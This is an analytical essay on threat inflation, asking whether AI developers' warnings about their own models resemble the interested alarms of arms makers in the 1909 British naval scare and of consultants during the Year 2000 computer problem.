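# Selling Protection Against Others' Threats and Warning About One's Own Product

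## How a seller can gain from alarm

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, more likely or closer than the evidence supports, whether knowingly or not. Political scientists developed the idea mainly to explain wars and military budgets, but it applies to any warning whose author profits when people believe it. Critics have accused arms makers, the consultants who prepared computers for the year 2000, and computer-security firms of threat inflation. They now also accuse the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In September 2026 the chief executives of two such companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, called their own models dangerous and asked for regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they have to gain.

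In the older cases, the one giving the warning is a remedy seller, which profits from a product or service that protects against a danger from elsewhere. Examples are a shipyard that warns of a foreign fleet and a security firm that warns of hackers. An AI developer instead issues a producer warning, a statement by a maker that its own product is dangerous. How much this difference matters depends on how sellers profit from exaggerating a danger and why public debate so often fails to correct the exaggeration.

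### Why exaggeration survives debate

A person can inflate a threat without lying. In *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter published by the Cato Institute, Benjamin Friedman imagines someone who warns beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, using the example of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The warning is true but omits how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. The philosophy paper *Democratic Alarmism* lists other ways to inflate a threat. A leader can overstate its severity, for example by saying that a virus kills 5% of those it infects when he believes the figure is nearer 1%. A leader can also make the danger seem closer in space or time, or present a possible outcome as inevitable. Describing only the worst case works well because people greatly overestimate the probability of an outcome that shocks them, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has found.

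Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses "threat inflation" more narrowly, only for knowing exaggeration, and uses "threat emphasis" when the speaker sincerely believes the danger is massive. Rosenberg admits that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. That is a good reason to prefer the wider definition, since outsiders can compare a claim with the evidence but usually can't know the speaker's motive.

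Four signs that require no mind-reading come from Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*. Any one of them is enough:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case assertions on many factual questions that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard that favours alarming evidence over reassuring evidence;
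- circular reasoning, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

The first sign doesn't help much with advanced AI, because disinterested experts disagree so widely that few claims fall outside the range of their views. The double standard is easier to look for.

Kaufmann examines the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Polls in late 2002 found that 70 to 90% of Americans expected Hussein to attack the United States sooner or later with weapons of mass destruction, although much of the contrary evidence already existed. Open debate in a democracy is supposed to weed out bad arguments, since the voters who would bear the burden of a war have every reason to examine the case for it. Kaufmann gives five reasons why this didn't happen. The administration reframed the issue from containing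 a regional aggressor to preventing an attack on Americans. It also controlled the intelligence. The presidency carried more authority than its critics did. The press, the opposition and independent experts were weak checks, and the attacks of September 11 had left a mood of crisis. Control of the intelligence is the most concrete of the five. Before Congress voted in October 2002, the White House released part of an intelligence estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents classified until July 2003.

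The political scientist Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005), so the five reasons are disputed. They also concern a government with its own spy agencies, and a company lacks a president's authority and a state's secrets. But a company does decide what outsiders learn about its product, and in that respect an AI developer is rather like the White House.

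Friedman's chapter explains the motive. Suppose a defence programme costs $300 million in a country of 300 million people, and ten contractors share the money. Each citizen pays a dollar and each contractor takes in $30 million. An afternoon spent finding out whether the threat justified the programme would be worth more to a citizen than the dollar, so most citizens sensibly don't bother, which economists call rational ignorance. The contractors have every reason to study the matter, hire experts and make their case. A programme that benefits a few people at everyone's expense therefore has organised advocates and hardly any opponents. The advocates also hold most of the information, because learning about foreign missiles, for example, requires satellites that few can afford.

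Friedman finds that the American armed services mostly cooperate, because each gets about the same share of the defence budget every year and all of them gain when the total grows. This weakens the air force's reason to correct the army when it exaggerates an enemy to get more soldiers, which would otherwise be to protect its own budget. Rosenberg quotes two other scholars who make a similar point, that many people gain by inflating a threat and nobody gains nearly as much by deflating one. When a danger recedes, the organisations built to meet it keep warning, perhaps more loudly than before, because they still need a reason to exist.

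Friedman observes that defence contractors rarely warn of threats themselves, because they are "too obviously biased to make compelling Cassandras." They sponsor studies, lobby and spread jobs across congressional districts, but leave officers, politicians and friendly experts to talk about the danger. AI executives, by contrast, warn about AI in their own names. Either they have overlooked a problem that arms makers understood long ago, or a seller's warning about its own product doesn't look biased in the same way.

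### The sceptic's argument

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out the same way. An insurer who knows nothing about a particular nineteen-year-old driver starts from the accident record of nineteen-year-old drivers. The sceptic about AI warnings reasons in the same manner:

1. People who stood to gain from an alarm have often inflated the threat.
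2. AI developers stand to gain from alarm about AI.
3. Without better evidence, a new warning deserves about as much credit as earlier warnings of its kind turned out to deserve.
4. Therefore listeners should discount the warnings of AI developers.

Sceptics usually leave the third premise unstated, though their argument relies heavily on it. The conclusion depends on what counts as "its kind", just as the insurer's estimate would change if the driver also turned out to be a professional chauffeur.

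Support for the first premise is easy to find but harder to weigh. The political scientist John Mueller wrote in Cato Unbound (2006) that every foreign threat Americans had come to accept as significant in recent decades was eventually exaggerated. That record is striking, but it includes only alarms that caught on. Mueller also notes that Americans stayed calm about asteroids and global warming. A list of famous alarms will therefore leave out the warnings that people ignored, including any that were right. *Democratic Alarmism* reports the sociologist Anthony Giddens's further point that a warning can look like scaremongering afterwards if it led people to prevent the disaster. Some of the apparent false alarms in Mueller's record may therefore be warnings that worked.

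Many people now assert the second premise. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", an echo of the military-industrial complex that Friedman describes. Some people on the left share this suspicion. In his 2026 Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, Richard Seymour interprets talk of extinction as a claim that the speaker's own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

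Even if all the premises hold, they only justify treating a company's warning as weaker evidence. They give no reason to believe the opposite, or to discount the findings of people with no stake in the companies.

### What a maker loses and gains

The obvious objection is that if the public believes a company that calls its own product a danger to humanity, customers might leave and legislators might restrict or ban the product, whereas a shipyard gets orders when its warnings are believed. Most makers have avoided such warnings about their own products. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and settled on asking for more research instead of directly fighting the health findings. He adds that the nuclear industry always played down the risk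 of accidents at its reactors.

Friedman expects little response to a threat when acting on it would put heavy costs on a few and spread the benefits over everybody. Strict rules for AI would do this, with a handful of companies bearing the costs. His theory also suggests that these companies would be the least likely to raise the alarm.

A producer's warning about its own product therefore looks like a statement against interest, a claim that would harm the speaker if listeners believed it. Listeners usually find such claims more credible for that reason. Under the law of evidence, courts sometimes admit a damaging remark that someone made outside the courtroom, because people seldom say such things about themselves unless they think them true.

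People disagree about whether AI warnings have hurt the companies. According to polls collected by Fortune (2026), most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and more than three-quarters trust it only rarely or sometimes. Fast Company Middle East partly blames AI's poor image on gloomy messages from the industry's own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead thinks the public has soured on AI because the industry hasn't yet delivered the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. If Amodei is right, the warnings have done the industry little harm, so they carry less weight as statements against interest.

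Sceptics reply that a maker can gain from alarm even if it loses some customers, for example by making its product look powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous sums must seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that a machine able to end civilisation can surely handle a customer's email. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who made a similar point about OpenAI, that frightening customers does no harm when they are paying for fearsome power.

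Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) shows how such an impression can form. In its system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training, failures and safety problems, OpenAI recounted an alarming episode without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. System cards resemble the warnings on medicines, but AI companies publish them voluntarily and choose what to include. The omission is another example of the ski-slope technique, which works whether the omission is deliberate or careless.

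A maker can also gain from rules adopted in response to alarm. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve established firms instead of the public. Mandatory testing before release might cost a large developer a small share of its budget but keep a smaller rival out of the market. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years. That answers the suggestion that it took up the cause just before its planned stock-market listing, but a company can still profit from a position it has held for years.

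Kayser-Bril and Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, think sellers also benefit because talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the military use of AI. Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, began speaking of the risk of extinction from AI in September 2023 and within months was pressing to weaken the EU's AI Act. The sequence is suggestive but doesn't establish that the first caused the second, and Kayser-Bril himself offers the motive as a guess. Finally, a maker can also become a remedy seller by selling safeguards against its own product.

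All this shows that a maker can profit from alarm, but not that the profits outweigh the losses. Some of the people best placed to judge have evidently thought they don't. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most large models run on, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. The balance probably depends on the audience. Hearing that a model is dangerously capable may lead an investor to buy shares but a hospital to cancel a contract.

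### Weighing a warning

An insincere speaker can give a warning as easily as a sincere one, so economists look for costly signals, acts that are a greater burden for an insincere speaker and are therefore evidence of sincerity. Asked about the companies' motives, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause delays any developer. One that believes in the danger gets some safety in return, while one that doesn't gets only a reputation for caution, so the insincere firm has less reason to pause. But a reputation for caution can be valuable to a company about to sell shares, and the more valuable it is, the weaker the pause is as evidence of sincerity.

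The likelihood ratio puts the value of a warning into a single number. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B:

**Likelihood ratio = P(warning | danger is real) ÷ P(warning | danger is not real)**

A ratio of 1 means that the warning was equally probable whether or not the danger is real, so it should change nobody's mind. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence of danger. A remedy seller has a reason to warn in both cases, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Defenders of AI developers object that a company is unlikely to invent a danger in its own product, so the probability of a false warning is small. Critics reply that this probability is larger than it looks. If makers tend to keep quiet about real dangers, as the cigarette companies did, the probability of a true warning is also low, and their silence is poor evidence of safety.

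Arguments about AI warnings often confuse whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker stands to gain, and whether the claim is true. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio answered that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not." Both can be right, because Coxon was talking about sincerity and Serazio about what the speaker stands to gain.

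People's interests can shape what they say without making them dishonest. Friedman remarks that people who choose careers in military analysis are more likely than most to believe in military force, and that new political leaders get into the habit of raising alarms partly because they come to believe them. AI companies probably attract people who already think the technology is very important. These employees could sincerely overestimate the danger, so their sincerity would be weak evidence that they are right.

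In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer Cal Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop at once and put all their resources into stopping everyone else, and that if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He overlooks a third position that a developer might honestly hold, that the danger is real but stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful rivals. That position is convenient for the developer, and it may also be mistaken. But Newport's argument is about the companies' honesty and duties, and even a dishonest speaker can warn of a real danger. *Democratic Alarmism* takes an example from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in which a politician, perhaps exaggerating on purpose, calls an approaching hurricane a "monster storm" to get people to evacuate.

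## An arms maker and the British naval scare of 1909

Critics of the arms trade have long treated Herbert Mulliner as the classic case of a man who frightened his country in order to sell it guns. Mulliner was managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, an English maker of guns and gun mountings. From May 1906 he warned the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, that the German arms firm Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make the same goods. In early 1909 a panic over German battleships swept Britain, and the government later ordered eight new battleships of its own. Much of what Mulliner had said about Krupp was right, although the forecasts behind the panic were badly wrong.

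The panic concerned dreadnoughts, a new and far more powerful type of battleship named after HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain began building in 1905. The slowest parts to make were the heavy guns and their mountings, the machinery that carries and turns them. The historian Matthew Seligmann explains in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that a country's output of battleships therefore depended on its gun factories at least as much as on its shipyards. So news about Krupp's gun workshops mattered, and Coventry had just built a factory for the same work.

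### A firm with idle machines

Three steel and shipbuilding companies set up Coventry Ordnance Works in 1905 to challenge Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth, which between them supplied the navy's big guns. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis's *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex* draws on the company's records to describe the owners' plan for a works costing about £200,000 that could arm one battleship a year. The Admiralty preferred its two existing suppliers. The Treasury ruled in 1906 that Coventry must be allowed to compete, but the firm got no Admiralty orders for heavy mountings until 1909.

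The Dominion's *Home News* (1910) quotes a letter in which Mulliner later explained how he had learned about Krupp. He had sent engineers abroad to buy machine tools for the largest mountings. They found the German toolmakers already building the same machines for Krupp, on orders at least ten times the size of Coventry's. Mulliner calculated that Krupp could soon produce at least twice as much as all of England, and far more quickly. In May 1906 he passed the news to the Admiralty through a general at the War Office.

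Captain Henry Jackson, the naval officer who dealt with the letter, wrote on it: "A confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable." The Admiralty could get one, because Krupp often let foreign officers tour its works at Essen. Philip Dumas, the naval attaché at the British embassy in Berlin, saw new construction everywhere when he visited in September 1906. A year later he learned that Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square metres each. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the director of naval intelligence noted that he merely confirmed what the Admiralty had been hearing from its own people.

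It is less clear that the Admiralty knew before Mulliner told it. Rear-Admiral John Jellicoe wrote in an internal minute that it had known in 1905, but the document that would support this date is missing. He was also writing in December 1909, when Mulliner was publicly accusing the Admiralty of ignoring him. According to the Evening Post's *Armoury of the World* (1909), the responsible minister told Parliament the date was early 1906. Still, Seligmann found that an American attaché had reported expansion "in every direction" at Essen in September 1905, so a British officer who toured the works that summer could hardly have missed it.

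Nobody seriously disputed that Krupp had expanded. According to Hansard (1909), the official record of debates, Reginald McKenna, First Lord of the Admiralty and the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the expansion was well known by the winter of 1907–8 and that Germany's enlarged building programme required it. A correspondent in The Spectator's *Lord Cawdor and Mr. Mulliner's Charges* (1909) pointed out that the financial press had reported Krupp's new capital and that its purpose was no secret. Germany had decided to build dreadnoughts, and Krupp had a near monopoly on the guns for them.

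### From workshops to battleships

Bigger workshops showed what Germany could build, but not what it intended to build. The alarm of 1909 also depended on the claim that Germany was secretly running ahead of its own timetable. German law set how many large warships the navy would start each year. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards already had orders for two battleships that the government was not due to order until the following April. Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and soon reported that the yards were collecting materials.

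The Admiralty sought a second opinion from Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and now a senior manager at Vickers. In February 1909 the Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it. He saw workmen laying the keel of a large battleship on a slip that a smaller cruiser had just left.

The Sea Lords, the admirals on the Admiralty's board, reasoned that a ship begun early would be finished early. One of them wrote privately to a colleague in January 1909 that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 and might have 21. The Sea Lords let it be known that they would resign together if the cabinet ignored them. McKenna asked for six new ships and later for eight. Winston Churchill and David Lloyd George, the chancellor, led the opposition in the cabinet, and Lloyd George called the evidence "contractors' gossip".

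During this quarrel Mulliner finally got a hearing. By his own account, as summarised in Dominion's *The Race for Ships* (1909), he had a series of interviews with ministers and defence officials in February and convinced them. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an article by the campaign site Arming All Sides, reports that he also met the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, at 10 Downing Street on 3 March and told him that German arms production had already sped up greatly. Within about ten days the government published a naval budget £2.8 million higher than the last, with four new dreadnoughts and a provision for ordering four more.

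McKenna defended it on 16 March in a speech printed in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909). He estimated that Germany might complete 13 of the new ships in 1911 and, if it also hurried the next year's batch, 17 by April 1912. Britain would then need 20. *The Spectator* (1909) reported that Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, estimated Germany could have 21 by July 1912 and perhaps 25. An opposition MP supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." But Germany had declared that it would not accelerate construction and would not have 13 such ships until the end of 1912, according to a question in Hansard's *House of Commons* for August 1909.

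| Source of the figure | German dreadnoughts, including battle cruisers | Date |
|---|---:|---|
| German government's declaration | fewer than 13 | before the end of 1912 |
| McKenna, if Germany accelerated further | 17 | April 1912 |
| Sea Lords' highest estimate | 21 | April 1912 |
| Balfour | 21 to 25 | July 1912 |
| Actual number, according to Seligmann | 10 | spring 1912 |

McKenna's contingency figure was 70% too high, and the Sea Lords' highest estimate was more than double the real number. (Arming All Sides puts the actual total at nine.) Britain had ordered the ships long before anyone could know this. In July 1909 McKenna announced that the government would build the second four ships, for completion by March 1912. In that speech, recorded in Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy*, he also cited new Italian and Austrian battleships, so the eight were not solely a response to Germany.

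The story of secret building was partly true. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval ministry, admitted that he had promised two contracts months early, one of them to Schichau. He said he had done it to get a better price, and that Schichau might have started work to avoid laying off workers. He still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of April 1909. In July McKenna still insisted that the only possible reason to lay down a ship early was to finish it as soon as possible, but neither ship entered service early.

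Seligmann thinks the Admiralty went wrong because its informants saw excellent factories and little of what slowed them down. The German navy kept changing its designs and inspected parts late. Krupp, whose gun shops had alarmed Mulliner, also delayed the fleet, because its combine with another company, Dillinger, made almost all the armour plate and rarely delivered it on time. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, while British yards, according to a later Admiralty memorandum, took 27. Whatever Krupp's machines could do, Germany did not finish ships at the greater speed Mulliner had predicted.

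There was a respectable case for building the eight ships anyway. Arthur Lee, who moved a censure motion against the government for doing too little, argued in Hansard's *Vote of censure* that only what Germany *could* do counted, because intentions might change in a week while a battleship took two years to build. A country that depended on seaborne trade had good reason to build extra ships as insurance. But Lee's argument doesn't make the worst case likely, and it means no assurance from Berlin could ever lower the estimate. Hansard (1912) records that Churchill, by then First Lord himself, told MPs that McKenna had been speaking of Germany's potential rate of construction and not its actual one. McKenna did make that distinction in his speech, but the public demanding eight ships had mostly lost sight of it.

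Seligmann finds that the Admiralty consistently put the worst interpretation on news from Germany, although he thinks it was probably being prudent after catching Tirpitz doing something he had always denied. Even if the Admiralty's forecasts were prudent, they inflated the threat, because early orders were only weak evidence that the ships would be finished early.

### Whose scare it was

Mulliner's reputation as the author of the scare grew afterwards. In a 1914 speech that a Welsh newspaper reported as *The Armaments Scandal*, the Labour MP Philip Snowden accused the arms firms of engineering scares when trade was slack and mocked ministers for receiving "commercial travellers and touts." Twenty years later, a speaker in Hansard's *Private manufacture of armaments* still called the case of Mulliner, the Coventry manager, the "classical illustration" of what was wrong with private arms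 makers.

The evidence for this version is Mulliner's obvious motive, the meetings just before the budget, and his own letters to the press. The letters are weaker evidence than they seem, because Mulliner wanted recognition for having warned the country and so had reason to exaggerate his influence. His critics also had reason to exaggerate it, since they wanted someone to blame. Arming All Sides says that McKenna's information about the secret build-up "probably" came from Mulliner but offers no document to prove it.

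Seligmann's case rests on attachés' dispatches, private letters, diaries and papers that the Admiralty printed for its own officers. They show that Heath was reporting early orders from October 1908. The Sea Lords signed their joint statement on 15 January 1909, some weeks before Mulliner's interviews with ministers. Mulliner may have helped to persuade a hesitant cabinet, but he can't have been the source of the admirals' belief. In 1913 the Admiralty still treated the early contracts as fact in its internal papers, long after they could have helped it win a budget.

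McKenna's conduct is also hard to explain as a trick. Asquith had chosen him partly because he was known for cutting military spending, and McKenna put his career at risk by reversing himself and threatening to resign. His willingness to take that risk is good evidence that he believed the intelligence, but the German fleet still came out seven ships short of his figure.

But the arms trade still plays a part in Seligmann's account. A senior Admiralty official later remembered Heath and Dawson as the two most important sources, and Dawson worked for Vickers, which had even more to gain from new battleships than Coventry did. Another report, that Krupp was buying machinery to build a fleet in secret, came from a representative of a different German arms company. Lloyd George's jibe about contractors was unfair to the attaché, but a good part of the confirmation did come from people in the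 arms trade. The Admiralty had asked for an unprejudiced source in 1906, and three years later it was relying on a competitor of the man it had distrusted. Seligmann supposes that it trusted Dawson because he had been a naval officer.

In Dawson's favour, he also reported things that did not help Vickers. After visiting the Blohm und Voss yard in Hamburg, he said it had laid down no warships beyond those the Admiralty knew about. Tirpitz's admission about Schichau also fitted what Dawson had seen from the ice.

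### What the warning earned

Mulliner had lost his job by early August 1909, before most of the orders arrived. Hansard (1909) records that in mid-July, four months after the panic, an MP complained that valuable plant at Coventry was standing idle for lack of heavy mounting orders, and that McKenna replied only that the firm had a trial order for guns. After leaving, Mulliner wrote to *The Times*, claiming that the Admiralty had ignored his 1906 warning and implying that it had kept the cabinet uninformed, according to the Otago Witness' *Extensions at Krupp's* (1909).

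In December Mulliner went further and accused the Admiralty of refusing contracts to Coventry until his fellow directors made him resign. He pointed out that the firm had received a contract within days of his departure. The Spectator (1910) reported that McKenna called the charges absurd and said Mulliner's departure was a matter for the firm. The timing looks bad for the Admiralty, but it had been reluctant to buy from Coventry since the firm's first years, so the missing orders alone don't prove that it was punishing Mulliner.

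The company replaced him with Rear-Admiral Reginald Bacon, the navy's former director of ordnance. In November 1909 one of the owners complained that drawings for 12-inch gun mountings were still unapproved at the Admiralty and trusted Bacon to take the matter up in person. Within a month the Admiralty had approved several. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis give the value of naval guns and mountings on the firm's books as £83,332 in November 1908, £428,413 in January 1910 and £1,117,333 in January 1912. But Coventry kept losing money because its production was inefficient, and its loss grew from £54,600 in 1908 to £187,200 in 1911.

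Mulliner's warning did not produce all those orders, since the whole trade was growing. Private firms' share of the navy's spending on guns and munitions rose from about 41% in 1909–10 to nearly 78% in 1913–14. Between 1908 and 1913, net profits doubled at Armstrong Whitworth and tripled at Vickers. A company selling a remedy can profit from an alarm that someone else raised, and may do better than if it had raised the alarm itself.

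Mulliner's case gives some support to the sceptic who discounts interested warnings, but discounting all his claims equally would have meant losing useful information. He knew about Krupp because he was in the business and was shopping for the same machines, so his knowledge came from the same work that gave him an interest. He was reliable about the orders his engineers had found, which others could check by visiting Essen, but much less reliable about how fast Krupp would produce guns. Jackson's request for confirmation was a better response than belief or dismissal. The Admiralty needed to apply the same caution to its own calculations, which assumed that a ship begun four months early would be finished four months early, though no one had established how long a German yard took to build one.

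## The Year 2000 computer problem and the firms paid to fix it

Anyone with a personal computer could test the warning about the year 2000, whereas British ministers in 1909 could not see inside a German shipyard. Peter de Jager, who later became one of the best-known people to give the warning, tested it around 1990. His employer's IBM office software had just malfunctioned on New Year's Day because it stored the year as a single digit, which had gone from 9 back to 0. As de Jager recalls in Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history*, he set the clock on his own computer to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched the machine off and waited. When he switched it on again, it showed the year as 1984.

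The fault was real, and nobody had to rely on a consultant to confirm it. People disagreed about how much damage it would do if left unfixed, and consultants also sold estimates of that damage.

### Two missing digits

From the 1950s to the early 1990s, programmers commonly stored years as two digits to save memory. To work out the age of someone born in 1965, such a program subtracted 65 from the last two digits of the current year. This worked in 1999, since 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 the program would calculate 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35. It might then reject the negative age and stop. Or it might ignore the minus sign and start paying a pension to a 35-year-old, which could be worse, because a wrong answer can spread to other systems before anyone notices.

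A programmer could easily correct a date by adding the missing digits or by making the program treat low numbers, such as 00 to 29, as the years 2000 to 2029. Finding every date was the expensive part. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, reports that the railway Union Pacific expected to need 100 people for a year to convert 12 million lines of code. Testing could account for up to half the total cost, because a correction in one place often caused an error in another.

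Embedded chips, the small processors inside pumps, traffic lights and medical devices, were more frightening. Some of them measured time by subtracting one clock reading from another, so a chip running through midnight might calculate that time had gone backwards. The New York Review of Books estimated that there were about 50 billion such chips. Nobody knew how many used dates, and engineers often couldn't repair one without replacing the machine around it.

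### The forecasts and who sold them

Gartner, a research firm that also advised companies on the problem, issued the most famous estimate of the repair bill, $600 billion worldwide. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) explains the calculation. Gartner took the 575 billion lines of code in use, assumed that their owners would check and rewrite every one, and multiplied by $1.10 per line. A rival research firm, Input, expected the bill to be $56 billion. Its analyst Charles Billingsley argued that about 80% of date routines needed no change because the software never did arithmetic with them. Bruce Hall of Gartner replied that companies would still have to pay someone to find out which routines those were.

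Hall had a point, but the price fell. In 1996 experts expected the cost of repairing a line of code to pass $4 by 1998. Automated tools instead cut it to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which national governments ran under United Nations auspices with World Bank money. At five cents a line, Gartner's 575 billion lines would have cost $29 billion to repair. The Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem* records another early estimate of $30 billion for the federal government alone, from the first congressional hearing in April 1996. The government eventually spent about $8.3 billion.

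Forecasts of damage were wilder. In October 1998 Gartner predicted that 66% of companies in critical industries such as health care and food processing would probably have at least one failure in a system they couldn't operate without. The figure was 50% for companies in Germany, Japan and some other trading partners. *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999), the printed hearing of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records Senator Robert Bennett announcing these numbers and saying that a witness would warn of 700,000 small firms at risk of closing or being crippled. Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages cost $US1.1 trillion* reported that Nick Gogerty, an analyst at the London firm International Monitoring, forecast $1.1 trillion of damage worldwide. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, predicted a world recession, mainly because he expected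 oil supplies to fail.

De Jager sold speeches, and his website, preserved as *YEAR 2000 Vendors*, printed customers' praise for them. The site also linked to conference listings, stock quotes and a directory of firms offering repairs. After the date passed, he put the site's address up for sale to the highest bidder, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *Yes, There's Life after Y2K, Even for Consultants*.

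Some of the most extreme forecasters clearly believed what they said. The computer scientist Peter Norvig quotes the software author Ed Yourdon, who wrote in March 1998 that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities would resemble Beirut in January 2000. Yourdon had already left New York for rural New Mexico. The move is strong evidence that he was sincere, but his forecast was completely wrong.

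But people with nothing to sell were worried too. Edward Kelley, a governor of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that the problem was "real and serious" and would cost American businesses at least $50 billion, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fed Official Calls Year 2000 Bug ‘Real and Serious’* reported. The companies paying for repairs kept raising their estimates. AT&T's went from $300 million to $900 million, according to the Senate committee's first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Consultants probably had not fooled all of AT&T's engineers, but the company could have been right about the cost of the work and wrong about how much of it was necessary.

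Nobody knows exactly how much the world spent on Year 2000 repairs, because companies mixed them with upgrades they wanted anyway. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gives most of the competing estimates.

| Source of the estimate | United States ($ billion) | Worldwide ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Commerce Department | about 100 | – |
| International Data Corporation, a market research firm | 134 | 320 |
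| Gartner | 150–225 | – |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | – | 200 (private organisations only) |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | 500 |

Brown and Campbell were confident only that total American spending was between $50 billion and $150 billion. Some of the higher figures come close to Gartner's 1996 forecast, but that doesn't show that Gartner was right about the danger, because people who believe a spending forecast can make it come true by spending the money.

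### A quiet night

The year 2000 began early in New Zealand and Australia, and very little happened. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) reports that the worst failure in either country was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in the press since 1998 that the danger was overblown.

Other places did have faults. The Senate committee listed dozens, though it couldn't verify each one:

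- The ground station of an American military intelligence satellite system failed shortly after midnight, Greenwich time.
- Seven nuclear power plants had minor glitches, none of them in safety systems.
- A bank's error delayed $50 million of Medicare payments by a day.
- The Navajo Nation police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked by hand until 19 January.
- In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down.

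Some of the trouble came from the repairs themselves. Manatee County in Florida sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after changes meant to prevent the Year 2000 problem. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores, filed for bankruptcy and partly blamed the unexpected cost of its repairs.

There were certainly more faults than these. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. Bennett told the Senate that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their failures, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Many small faults, such as wrong invoices, could have gone unreported for that reason, but a national power cut would have been noticed anyway.

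The economist W. Brian Arthur turned the argument that followed into a fable in Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000). Just before the year 1000, a German town hears that rats are coming and hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the embarrassed town leaders summon the preventers to complain. But the town would be free of rats whether the preventers had done their job or there had never been any rats. Similarly, a quiet night at a bank that had spent years on repairs couldn't show whether the repairs had been needed. Only systems that nobody had repaired could help answer that question.

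### Those who paid and those who waited

Quiggin therefore looked at countries that had done little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. In November 1999 a British business group, Taskforce 2000, told travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Contrary to the forecasts, these places came through about as well as the United States and Australia. This is the best evidence that people inflated the threat, because successful prevention can't explain why countries that did so little also avoided disaster.

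Defenders reply that low spending didn't always mean little repair. The Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, and its figures ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. It attributed part of the gap to the biggest spenders' heavier dependence on computers. That can't be the main reason, because the figures already allow for the number of systems. The fall in prices is a better explanation. If the cost of fixing a line dropped from more than a dollar to a few cents, a country that started in 1999 could do the same work for a fraction of the money. It could also learn from others which power-station controls and lifts were safe. The Senate committee added that many countries did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, that multinational companies had repaired their own plants abroad, and that some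 organisations simply set their clocks back.

Quiggin objects that if Italy could wait and borrow other people's solutions, Australia could have done so too. That is a fair point about Australia, but not every country could have borrowed solutions, since somebody had to write the tools and test the lifts. So the comparison can show that a typical country could safely have spent less, but not what would have happened if every country had waited. Italy's experience also doesn't show that no repairs were needed, because its policy was to repair critical systems and leave the rest. That was close to Quiggin's own recommendation of "fix on failure" for everything except a few vital systems.

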